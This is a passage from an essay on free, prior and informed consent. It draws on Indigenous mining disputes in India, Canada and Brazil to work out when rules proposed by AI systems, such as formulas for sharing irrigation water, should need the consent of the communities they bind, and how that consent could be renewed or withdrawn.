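This result is more convincing than a vote called by a mine's opponents, because the state government, which owned the mining corporation, picked the villages and had good reason to choose ones that might approve the mine. Its choice also shows how easily a proponent's ally can narrow the electorate. If seven of the twelve villages had said yes, the other villages in the hills could not have voted against the mine.

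Several things made the refusal effective. The mine still lacked its clearance, so a refusal left the summit as it was. The Forest Rights Act of 2006 gave the assemblies a recognised legal role, and a judge's presence made it hard to rewrite the minutes afterwards, which villagers say happened in Hasdeo Arand. Campaigners allied with the Dongria Kondh had also taken the case to Vedanta's shareholders, and the Church of England sold its stake in 2010.

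The Supreme Court did not give the villages a general veto, however. It asked them to rule on their own rights and left the final decision to the ministry, which had already rejected the mine once. A ministry determined to approve the mine might have argued that the religious sites could be fenced off. The villages' refusal held partly because the national government was willing to respect it.

In 2016 the Supreme Court turned down the mining corporation's attempt to have the assemblies vote again. This protected the villagers from being asked repeatedly until they agreed. The mountain remained unmined in 2025, but the refinery kept running on bauxite from elsewhere. In 2023 Vedanta won an auction for the Sijimali deposit in the same part of Odisha, where villagers say that someone forged their assemblies' consent. Stopping one mine did not reduce the demand for bauxite, and part of the pressure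 to mine moved to communities that received less public attention.

The law has weakened too. Forest rules issued in 2022 let the central government give final approval before anyone has checked that the village assemblies agree, and leave that check to the states. Villages that refuse a project, as those at Niyamgiri did, would then have to get an approval overturned instead of preventing it.

### Agreements that could have gone the other way

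Genuine consent is harder to identify than an effective refusal, because a project that proceeds looks much the same whether the community wanted it or gave up opposing it. The most useful evidence is whether the community could have refused the project and whether it has refused others.

The Tahltan Nation's territory covers about a tenth of British Columbia. Many Tahltan people work in mining, but Tahltan opposition also helped end Shell's plan to drill for gas in the Klappan, where three major salmon rivers begin. Shell gave up its rights there in 2012.

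In June 2022 the Tahltan government and British Columbia signed an agreement about Eskay Creek, an old gold and silver mine that Skeena Resources wanted to reopen as an open pit. It was the first agreement under section 7 of DRIPA, the province's act on UNDRIP. Section 7 allows the province to make a decision conditional on an Indigenous government's consent. The Tahltan would assess the mine's effects themselves, and the province could not issue an environmental certificate unless they consented. A second agreement, in November 2023, covered changes to the Red Chris copper and gold mine.

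The Eskay Creek agreement set out the consequence of a refusal before the Tahltan Nation's government decided whether the mine could go ahead. UNDRIP does not set out such a consequence. Consent had two parts. The Nation's government decided on the mine, and Tahltan members voted in favour of a separate agreement with Skeena on its impacts and benefits. Skeena has been aiming to start production in 2027.

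The agreements are vulnerable because they rest on section 7 of DRIPA, and the new provincial government wants to repeal the act. Unless the repeal preserves existing agreements or another law takes the act's place, the Tahltan could lose their power to refuse later decisions about the same mines. A community whose consent is meant to last for decades should check how easily the other side can change the law its agreement depends on.

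The Cinta Larga, who live on rich diamond deposits in Brazil's western Amazon, have had difficulty consenting to mining on their land. The 1988 constitution permits mining on Indigenous land only under conditions set by law, and Congress has never passed that law. The Cinta Larga therefore could not mine legally, but illegal miners came anyway. According to The Northern Miner's *Brazil's top court breaks Indigenous mining deadlock* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling in August that lets Cinta Larga communities explore for minerals in four territories, under temporary safeguards, until Congress passes the law.

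If a people's decision counts only when they refuse, outsiders are still deciding how they may use their land. The ruling may nonetheless be uncomfortable for those who see FPIC mainly as a defence against mines. It doesn't show that most Cinta Larga want mining, and diamonds could enrich a few leaders while everyone lives with the damage. These are reasons to ensure that the communities decide fairly and that neighbours downstream are protected, but they don't justify keeping the decision from the communities.

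### KSM: an approval that outlived its facts

KSM, a proposed gold and copper mine near Eskay Creek in northwestern British Columbia, raises a different problem, which is how long an approval should last. The mine could operate for up to 52 years. The province issued its environmental certificate in July 2014, but the certificate would expire unless the company, Seabridge Gold, had "substantially started" the project by 2019.

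The province extended the deadline twice, once so that Seabridge could look for new commercial arrangements and once because of the pandemic. In July 2024 it decided that the project had substantially started, so the 2014 certificate would remain valid for the life of the mine.

In 2014 the province regarded the Tsetsaut Skii km Lax Ha as part of the Gitxsan Nation, whose territory lies further east. The Tsetsaut Skii km Lax Ha said that they were a separate people with their own land. An updated study, which they received in December 2021, showed that the mine's huge waste facility would be inside their territory. Seaman explains in *BC Supreme Court reaffirms that Crown consultation obligations to Indigenous peoples* that the province changed its database in 2023 but did not consult them more deeply before making the 2024 decision.

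The province argued that it had consulted the nation before 2014 and could do so again over later permits. In June 2026 Justice Emily Burke of the B.C. Supreme Court disagreed and quashed the decision. She relied on an earlier case which held that whether a project may still proceed after years of delay is a new question, separate from whether it should have been approved. CKPG Today's *B.C. court finds province didn't properly consult First Nation* (2026) reported that she gave the nation 90 days to make submissions.

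The two sides then disagreed about what the court had ruled. Seabridge said that the court had confirmed the decision was reasonable. But according to *British Columbia court reopens Seabridge Gold's approval fight*, Burke had quashed the decision and said that she did not need to rule on a separate challenge to its reasonableness. Both sides asked her to clarify. In November she sent the matter back to the province and required "deep consultation" (Powless, 2026, *Court quashes B.C. mine's substantial start determination, orders consultation*). Seabridge maintains in *Court Decision on Court Orders Leaves Environmental Assessment Approval Unaffected* (2026) that the environmental approval itself is unaffected.

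The ruling gives the nation another hearing but no power to refuse. Seaman points out that the judgment never mentions consent. The same government will decide again, after Seabridge has spent $1.2 billion on the site, $208 million of it since applying for the 2024 decision. The company said in June that it would keep working in the meantime. As at Belo Monte, money spent before the decision makes refusal look more wasteful.

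The province also has a reasonable case for limiting how often it reopens an approval. No company could finance a 52-year mine if every new historical study put its certificate in doubt. The deadline was a compromise that made Seabridge build promptly or justify the delay. Here the new information came before the deadline was settled, and it concerned where most of the waste would go. A court might well reach a different result over a minor map revision or a mine that had been operating for ten years.

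### Support that ends

In June Seabridge's chief executive thanked the Nisga'a and Tahltan Nations and the Gitxsan Hereditary Chiefs Office for their continued support. On 20 August the Gitxsan Huwilp government withdrew its support for the KSM mine (Cassels, 2026, *Gitxsan Huwilp rescinds support for KSM*). *First Nations group pulls support for Seabridge's KSM* (The Northern Miner, 2026) reported that the Huwilp government wanted better consultation. Seabridge replied that the Gitxsan had already had "extensive opportunity" to be consulted (Cassels, 2026, *Seabridge says Indigenous nation was given 'extensive opportunity' for consultation*).

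Withdrawing support did not stop the project, because the project had never legally depended on that support. A withdrawal can embarrass a company or worry its investors, but it has legal force only if the original consent did. Otherwise, a community that changes its mind is in the same legal position as one that never agreed.

There are good reasons to restrict a community's right to withdraw its consent to a mine. A community that could withdraw at any time could hold out for more money once the mine was built, like the last people on the pipeline route. An agreement can address this by letting the community withdraw freely until construction begins, and afterwards only if the company breaks the agreement or the facts change in ways it lists. Seaman likewise advises companies to negotiate terms for changed circumstances.

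A change of owner can also require consultation. In January 2026 the B.C. Supreme Court set aside the province's approval of a forest licence transfer from a sawmill company to a corporation owned by the Kitsumkalum First Nation. The Gitanyow hereditary chiefs had tried to buy logging rights in their territory and objected to the transfer, the law firm MLT Aikins reports. The transfer created no new right to cut trees, but the court still required deep consultation, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Consultation commitments and commercial consequences*. Another company may log the same trees very differently, and the Gitanyow lost a chance to log them themselves.

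### Which updates need fresh consent

A mine's design may change a few times in a decade, but an AI system that runs a rule could change every week as engineers fix faults, add data or replace the underlying model. The people subject to the rule would not have time to vote on every update, but if they voted on none, they might soon live under a rule they had never approved.

It makes more sense to decide whether an update needs consent by looking at its results than at the size of the technical change. A complete rewrite of the software might leave every decision the same, while one altered number could ruin a farm. If farmers have approved a system that divides irrigation water between them, the authority could test the old and new versions on past rainfall before each update and compare every farm's share. An update that moves no farm's share by more than 2 percent could go ahead with notice.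 A larger change would need the farmers' consent.

Each update has to be compared with the version the farmers approved, not with last month's. If each monthly update cut the small farms' water by 1 percent, none would reach the 2 percent limit on its own. But after two years, those farms would have lost 21 percent of their water without a vote.

Some changes should need consent whatever the test shows:

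- a new purpose, such as using the farmers' water records to set their taxes;
- a new group of people under the rule;
- a new operator, for the reason that the Gitanyow case illustrates;
- the removal of a human decision or a right of appeal.

Replacing the AI model is a borderline case. Two models with the same instructions may treat unusual applications differently, and a test on past cases contains few unusual ones. For a season, the authority could run both models but act only on the old one's results, and show the farmers where the results differ.

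KSM illustrates the opposite risk, that conditions change while the rule stays the same. A formula that was fair when the river was full may leave the lowest farms with nothing in a long drought, even though the software is unchanged. The original agreement could therefore name events that reopen it, such as two dry years in a row or new evidence about who depends on the water. Someone other than the operator should decide whether such an event has happened, because an operator who likes the rule has little reason to notice.

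Urgent repairs need an exception. If a fault is sending all the water to one canal, the authority should fix it the same day. The repair could lapse after 60 days unless the farmers approve it, which would stop officials from routinely using the exception to avoid seeking consent.

Farmers could also avoid many votes by approving a range of adjustments in advance. They might let the system move up to 5 percent of the water between canals as the weather changes, and keep every other decision for themselves. This is still consent, provided they have seen what the system would do at both ends of the range.

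### Renewal or withdrawal

An AI-run rule can expire unless people renew their consent, or continue until they withdraw it. These arrangements can give opposite results. Suppose 100 farmers adopted a rule that needed 60 votes to pass, and after three years only 45 still support it. If ending the rule also takes 60 votes, it continues, because only 55 farmers oppose it. If renewing it takes 60 votes, it ends.

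Renewal protects people better from a system that has gradually lost support, and it requires the operator to ask, while a withdrawal depends on some farmer finding the time to organise one. But renewal also lets a minority end a system that most people want. For example, it would fail with 59 supporters. A simple majority for both renewal and withdrawal would avoid these gaps, though a rule that threatens some farmers' livelihoods might deserve the higher threshold each time.

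People should be able to withdraw consent more easily from rules that can be reversed than from a mine. An authority that stops using an AI program loses the licence fee and some staff training, while a mining company may lose a billion dollars of tunnels. If the authority signed a ten-year contract with a software company before asking the farmers for consent, it is responsible for the cancellation fee, which is a poor reason to refuse to let them withdraw.

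Dependence on the software is the greater obstacle to withdrawing consent. After five years, the official who used to divide the water may have retired, the paper maps may be out of date, and the gates may open only on a signal from the software. The farmers could then be unable to withdraw safely, even with a full legal right to do so.

The farmers therefore need to choose a replacement before they first say yes. Going back to the last version they approved is the easiest option if they object to a recent change. If they object to the system as a whole, the authority needs an older method that still works, such as fixed shares and a person who can open the gates by hand. It could use that method for one week every year, when a mistake would do little damage, to check whether anyone still knows how. The authority should also keep the farmers' records in a form that another system can read,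 so that the first software company can't hold on to them.

Essential services cannot always stop at once, so a withdrawal of consent might take effect after 30 days, though any part of the system causing serious harm would stop immediately. During the notice period, the operator should make no further changes except to prevent accidents. Otherwise, it could use that time to do what the farmers had just rejected.

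Ending the system also does not compensate a farmer whose crop has already failed. If the authority kept a record of each decision, an independent assessor could work out how much water the farm would have received under the approved version and what the shortfall cost the farmer. The authority could set aside money for such claims when the system starts, while it is still trying to win the farmers' votes.

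## Should AI-proposed rules need the consent of those they bind?

The irrigation authority in the earlier examples asks farmers for their consent, but it may not have to. The argument that it must has three premises:

1. Outsiders who design binding rules for a community need its agreement before the rules take effect.
2. An AI system that proposes rules, and the organisation that operates it, are outsiders to the community.
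3. Approval by someone else, such as a minister or an expert reviewer, does not supply the community's agreement.
4. AI-proposed rules therefore need the consent of the communities they bind.

### Which premises hold

The first premise is too broad. A food safety agency in the capital makes rules for a village bakery, and few people think the village has to agree first. A town that dumps sewage in a river also shouldn't be able to refuse a rule that protects people downstream, because it has no claim to use the river as a sewer. The premise is more plausible when a rule could do serious, lasting damage to something a community depends on and has a claim to, such as its pasture or drinking water.

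On the second premise, an AI system is clearly an outsider, because it won't go short of water if it divides the water badly. But its operator may be an insider, and whether a draft counts as foreign depends on who instructs the drafter and who can replace it. If three villages form a cooperative, write an AI agent's instructions and can dismiss it, the agent's draft is no more foreign than one from a lawyer they hired. A human consultant sent by the ministry would be as much an outsider as the ministry's AI.

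Using AI only to draft a rule mostly makes no difference to whether the rule needs consent, since a sensible rule is no worse because a model wrote it. The speed of AI drafting and a model's ability to make predictions about voters are reasons to give people more time and disclosure rather than a new right to refuse.

AI makes more difference when it also carries out the rule it proposes. A ministry that wanted to change the water shares used to depend on the villagers who opened the gates and cleaned the channels. If they thought the change unjust, they could ignore it and force the ministry to bargain. Software-controlled gates remove this informal veto. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), which describes European and American AI governance as "administration without consent", argues for a right to withhold obedience from systems that overstep their bounds.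 A formal right to refuse would restore some of the power that people lose to automation.

The third premise holds for reviewers and experts. They can confirm that a rule is lawful and that its figures add up, but their approval is not the consent of the people it binds, just as a second surgeon's endorsement of an operation is not the patient's consent. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) similarly distinguishes performance from authorisation. A company that adds appeals and written reasons may decide more fairly without showing why it should be the one to decide. The premise fails for representatives the community has authorised to decide the matter, because they can consent on its behalf.

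The argument therefore supports requiring a community's consent to an AI-proposed rule only if the rule could do serious, lasting damage to something the community depends on and has a claim to, and if its drafter is accountable to someone other than the community. A bus timetable, for example, would not need consent. The objection that states rarely have anyone's actual consent is weaker here, because the requirement covers one new rule at a time.

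### Indigenous rights and everyone else's

Article 19 of UNDRIP already applies to measures that affect Indigenous peoples, whoever drafts the text, so they don't need a separate argument for consent to rules proposed by AI. At a UN panel on AI in July 2026, a Philippine human rights commissioner called for Indigenous peoples to be involved from the earliest stages of design, and the Hawaiian historian Noelani Arista asked more broadly, "Do we or anyone else on the planet have a right to refusal?" An article in the UN Chronicle in September 2026 proposed that FPIC cover the whole life of an AI system, including its revision.

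Some defenders of Indigenous rights have good reason to be wary of extending free, prior and informed consent to other groups. Unlike a suburb, many Indigenous peoples governed themselves before the present state existed. In July 2023 three UN bodies on Indigenous peoples' rights urged UN agencies not to equate Indigenous peoples with minorities, vulnerable groups or "local communities". They also asked the parties to environmental treaties to stop using the phrase "Indigenous Peoples and local communities". The UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues (2025) has since welcomed further work on the need for a clear distinction.

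Giving every town a right called FPIC could, in practice, weaken that right for Indigenous peoples. A government might find it unworkable for roads and sewers and reduce it to a public hearing. It could then offer Indigenous peoples the same hearing. Pooling the votes of everyone in an area could also let recent settlers outvote an Indigenous people on its own land.

These are strong reasons not to extend FPIC itself, but other people can have a right to refuse on other grounds. Patients can refuse surgery without weakening the Saramaka's claim to their forest, because people don't confuse the two rights. A right to refuse AI-proposed rules should have its own name and justification, and Indigenous peoples should always decide separately.

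Sierra Leone has already extended the right to consent to people who hold land under customary law, whether or not they are Indigenous. Its *The Customary Land Rights Act, 2022* bars any investment on customary land without written free, prior and informed consent. That consent must come from at least 60 percent of the adult members of the family that owns the land, or from "a fair representation of the community" with rights to it. The act's weak point is that it does not define "fair representation", so an investor could gather a group of supporters and claim that they fairly represent the community.

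A director of SOCFIN, the country's biggest agribusiness company, predicted that the law would "block any investment" and expose companies to "enormous" blackmail, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Before the law, landowners received a rent set by the state at $2.50 an acre a year, so the company had an obvious interest in the old system. Hold-outs are still a real problem, and another reason to require consent only for serious matters.

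### When a legislature has approved the rule

Defenders of representative government argue that the legislature's approval is the people's consent, or as near to it as a large country can get, because voters choose legislators to make laws and can remove them. In their view, it doesn't matter who wrote the draft, since civil servants and lobbyists wrote many drafts long before AI did. They also object that a separate local vote would let a few villages overrule a parliament that answers to millions and has to weigh the villages' crops against a town's hospital.

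For a law that treats everyone alike, such as a speed limit, this seems right. Legislators and their voters live under it, so they have a reason to fix it if it is bad. The answer is weaker for a rule that applies to only one valley. If 1,200 households in a country of five million dislike their water rule, no legislator from elsewhere is likely to lose a seat over it. The legislature may never see the rule, because years ago it gave a ministry the power to make such rules.

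The answer is weakest for Indigenous peoples. Article 19 explicitly covers legislation, so passing a law can't in itself satisfy the duty to seek consent first. Rollo points out that Canadian governments and courts increasingly speak of negotiation between nations. In a real negotiation, one nation's parliament can't consent on the other nation's behalf.

A legislature can also authorise local consent instead of competing with it. It could reserve enough water for the hospital and let the people in the valley agree on how to divide the rest.

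### Consent from millions

A national rule on disability benefits might bind ten million people. If each of them spent half an hour reading about it, that would take five million hours, or about 2,500 years of full-time work. If the government proposed a hundred such rules a year, each person would have 50 hours of reading, which hardly anyone would do. Most votes would be uninformed, and small organised groups would decide the rest.

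Countries already count millions of votes in referendums, so the number of people is less of an obstacle than the number of rules they would have to vote on. Consent is practical for a few serious rules, especially when they affect a small group, such as the people in a valley who share a river.

There may be no good equivalent for benefit rules. People could vote once on a few limits, such as a ban on software stopping a payment before a human hearing, and leave the formula to the legislature. Someone who lost money under the formula would not have consented to it in any strong sense, so she would need a fast appeal. The objection therefore succeeds against requiring consent for every AI-proposed rule, but it does not apply to the valley.

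### When the majority is the danger

A vote can also make an injustice look legitimate. Two upstream villages could outvote a third and take most of its water.

*Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) suggests when a majority has reason to restrain itself. In its experiment, groups of four played an investment game in which one player often started with more coins than the other three. Players could put coins into a shared fund, which grew by 60 percent, and a rule then divided the proceeds. The researchers trained an AI system to design a rule that would win votes. Participants played under both this rule and a rival, then voted between them. The AI's rule won 66.2 percent of votes against equal division, 60.8 percent against returns based only on each player's own contribution, and 54.5 percent, its narrowest win, against a rule that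 rewarded players for the share of their coins they put in.

The researchers also trained a version with simulated players who cared only about their own returns. When players started with unequal amounts, its rule gave most of the money to the three poorer players, who had enough votes to pass it. But the richer player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group earned less. Overall, 57.2 percent of participants preferred the first design.

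The poorer players needed the richer player's coins, so they lost money if they treated that player badly. A downstream village has no such protection, because it can't hold back water that hasn't reached it. Without a practical way to resist, the village needs a legal right to refuse.

Majority consent is therefore not enough. Some guarantees, such as drinking water for every household, should hold however people vote, and a group that faces a serious harm that others do not should decide separately whether to consent. Losing a vote does not by itself give a minority this right. Villages have a good claim to it if they had their own canals and meetings before anyone proposed the rule. Farm labourers scattered across several villages are a harder case, since a rule could ruin them but they have no assembly to refuse it.

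### Review, authorship and participation

Other safeguards are easier to apply than consent, and for many rules they may be sufficient.

| Safeguard | What it secures | Does a "no" from the people bound stop the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | An official checks for mistakes and takes responsibility | No, only the official's "no" does |
| Public authorship | A public body adopts the rules, gives reasons and hears challenges | Only if its procedure includes a binding vote |
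| Right of participation | People influence a system's goals, data and oversight | Only if they have the final decision |
| Rules that users can change | Users can fit the rules to local conditions and repair them | Sometimes, depending on how the users decide |

Human review, which the UAE's new decree-law requires, can catch a misplaced decimal or an unlawful clause. But the agency may be solely responsible for that review. For *Between Niti and Nyaya*, Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues (2026) read 49 AI governance documents from 19 US states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. One North Carolina framework directs agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but includes a disclaimer that it creates no enforceable right. Gaikwad and colleagues warn that public inventories and plans could build trust in government AI before anyone has a binding way to challenge it.

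The US federal government came closer to letting individuals refuse in 2024, when it told agencies to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. The replacement policy of April 2025 kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out. An opt-out would suit a benefit claim better than rules for sharing a river, because one farm can't opt out of how its neighbours share the water.

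Abiri's proposal, public authorship, concerns the rules that AI systems follow. A legislature, agency or other recognised public body would adopt these rules, publish its reasons and renew them through public procedures. Citizens' panels could take part, and the body would have to adopt their recommendations or justify departing from them. This would be a large improvement on a company writing the rules alone, but the public body could still override a panel's refusal by giving reasons. Abiri accepts this, since the aim of letting people challenge decisions is "not to guarantee agreement". Like Weber, he measures legitimacy by what the public believes, so a rule can be legitimate even if a refusal was overridden.

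Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a "Right to AI", under which communities would help set an AI system's objectives, data practices and acceptable risks. They describe four levels of involvement, in which people are consumers, give feedback to a company, rely on government control, or control the system themselves. People have decisive authority only at the fourth level. Mushkani and colleagues recommend local AI councils that would begin as advisers and might gain power later. They also warn of "participation-washing", in which organisers invite people to take part but give them no real influence.

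Participation can improve a rule even if the participants cannot veto it. In the WeBuildAI project, donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff jointly designed an algorithm for allocating donations. In tests on past data, the algorithm sent more donations to organisations in poorer areas with limited access to food than human staff had sent. Critics object that local bodies may lack expertise or entrench local prejudices. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that in fields such as aviation, communities could set the goals while specialists handle the technical details.

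### Ostrom and rules that users can change

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without exhausting them. In 1990 she set out eight principles that long-lasting arrangements tended to follow. One is that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them, and another is that the government respects their right to make rules. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) examined 91 later studies and concluded that the evidence supports the principles well. In one comparison Ostrom reported, 18 of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well, a larger share than among government-run systems.

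Farmers may have kept control mainly of the easier canals, so the comparison does not prove that their rules caused the success. Taking part in a change also gives users less power than being able to stop it, and an arrangement can last for centuries while treating some users badly. Even so, Ostrom's work is good evidence against assuming that users need an outsider to write their rules.

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested a planner for people who could not talk, vote or organise. In each of 160 groups, four people repeatedly received money from a shared pool and chose how much to return. The pool grew by 40 percent of what they put back. When everyone got equal shares, all four people were still active after 40 rounds in only 5 percent of groups. When shares depended on past returns, no group kept all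 four active, because people who fell behind had less to give back and so received even less.

An AI planner kept all four players active in 55 percent of groups. It gave more when the pool was full and temporarily cut the shares of people who returned little. The researchers studied its behaviour and built a simpler rule they could explain, which worked about as well and was more popular. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), a simulation study, also favours extracting understandable rules over deploying the planner itself.

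AI may therefore find good rules that a group would struggle to discover, and people can often understand these rules. But the players had no say over the rules only because the experiment was designed that way. Villagers can talk to each other, so an AI system can propose a rule and let them amend it and decide whether to adopt it.

### A hypothetical river

Suppose three villages, each with 400 households, share a river. Upper is nearest the source, Middle comes next, and Lower, whose people are Indigenous, is furthest downstream. A regional water authority wants an AI agent to propose new rules for the dry season. The villages and all the figures are hypothetical.

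Before the agent drafts anything, the villages and the authority agree on what will happen if they don't adopt new rules. The river supplies 120 units of water a week in the dry season, and each village takes 40. Without new rules, villagers will go on opening the gates by hand and these shares will continue, with equal cuts if the river falls, so no village can lose water by refusing.

The authority first wants to tell the agent to maximise total crop value. The village of Lower objects because its fields are the least productive, so the parties ask for two drafts. The first maximises crop value and gives Upper 48 units, Middle 46 and Lower 26. The second must leave every village at least as much water as it has now. The agent finds that repairing a leaking canal would save 9 units a week, enough to give Upper 45, Middle 43 and Lower 41. The villages may amend both drafts, and in the agenda-setter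 model this limits the drafter's power.

Each village chooses how it will decide, and the authority has no say in that choice. Upper and Middle give every household one vote. Lower's assembly decides under its own customs, and in this example it also chooses a household vote. A household vote is simple but lets one person decide for everyone at home. Sierra Leone's act counts adults instead, and requires the minutes of a community's meeting to record the decision of both its men and its women.

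Every household then gets a page showing how much water its fields would have received under each draft over the last ten years. The villages also see the agent's instructions and the cost of the canal repair, and the authority pays for an adviser they choose. Sierra Leone's act requires investors to disclose risks and a business plan before talks begin, but it only permits the government to fund legal help, whereas the villages need funding for their adviser to be guaranteed.

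The table shows possible votes on the two drafts, and on a third proposal for a valley with a different default.

| Proposal | Yes in Upper | Yes in Middle | Yes in Lower | Total yes | Simple majority of all 1,200 | Separate majority in each village |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft: 48, 46 and 26 units | 360 | 320 | 60 | 740 | Passes | Fails |
| Second draft: 45, 43 and 41 units | 260 | 250 | 230 | 740 | Passes | Passes |
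| Equal shares of 40, where Upper now takes 60, Middle 35 and Lower 25 | 20 | 300 | 380 | 700 | Passes | Fails |

The first two drafts have the same total support, so a count of all households does not distinguish them. But the first would take 35 percent of Lower's water against the wishes of 340 of its 400 households. It would still pass under a 60 percent threshold, and a two-thirds threshold would defeat both drafts, including the second, which most households in every village support. Requiring each village's separate consent would block only the first draft.

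The third proposal shows the drawback of separate consent. Upper takes half the river and can keep it by refusing, even though most households in the valley want equal shares. Here a simple majority gives the fairer result. Separate consent protects whatever default the villages start with, so if they dispute the default, a court or another independent body should first decide what each village is entitled to. Upper could then refuse any proposal that gave it less than its entitlement, but it could not keep more than that by refusing.

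In the original valley, the villages adopt the second draft for a trial of one dry season, just as players in the 2022 experiment tried the rules before voting on them. The agent recommends settings, but people move the gates, and a gauge shows how much water reaches Lower. If Lower gets less than 40 units for two weeks in a row while the river is at its normal level, the old shares return at once. After the season the villages vote again, and the rule continues only if all three agree. If the season was unusually wet, they can extend the trial, because the rule matters most when water is short.

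After that, any village can withdraw at the end of a season. All three draw on the same river, so one village can't leave on its own, and a withdrawal restores the old shares of 40 units for everyone. But the repaired canal saves 9 units, and if the villages split these equally after a withdrawal, each would have 43. Lower gets only 41 under the rule, so it would gain by withdrawing as soon as the repairs were finished. The agreement therefore has to settle in advance what happens to the saved water, for example by keeping it in a shared reserve for droughts. Lower would then get only 40 units if it withdrew, and would probably do so only if the rule had worked badly for it in some other way.
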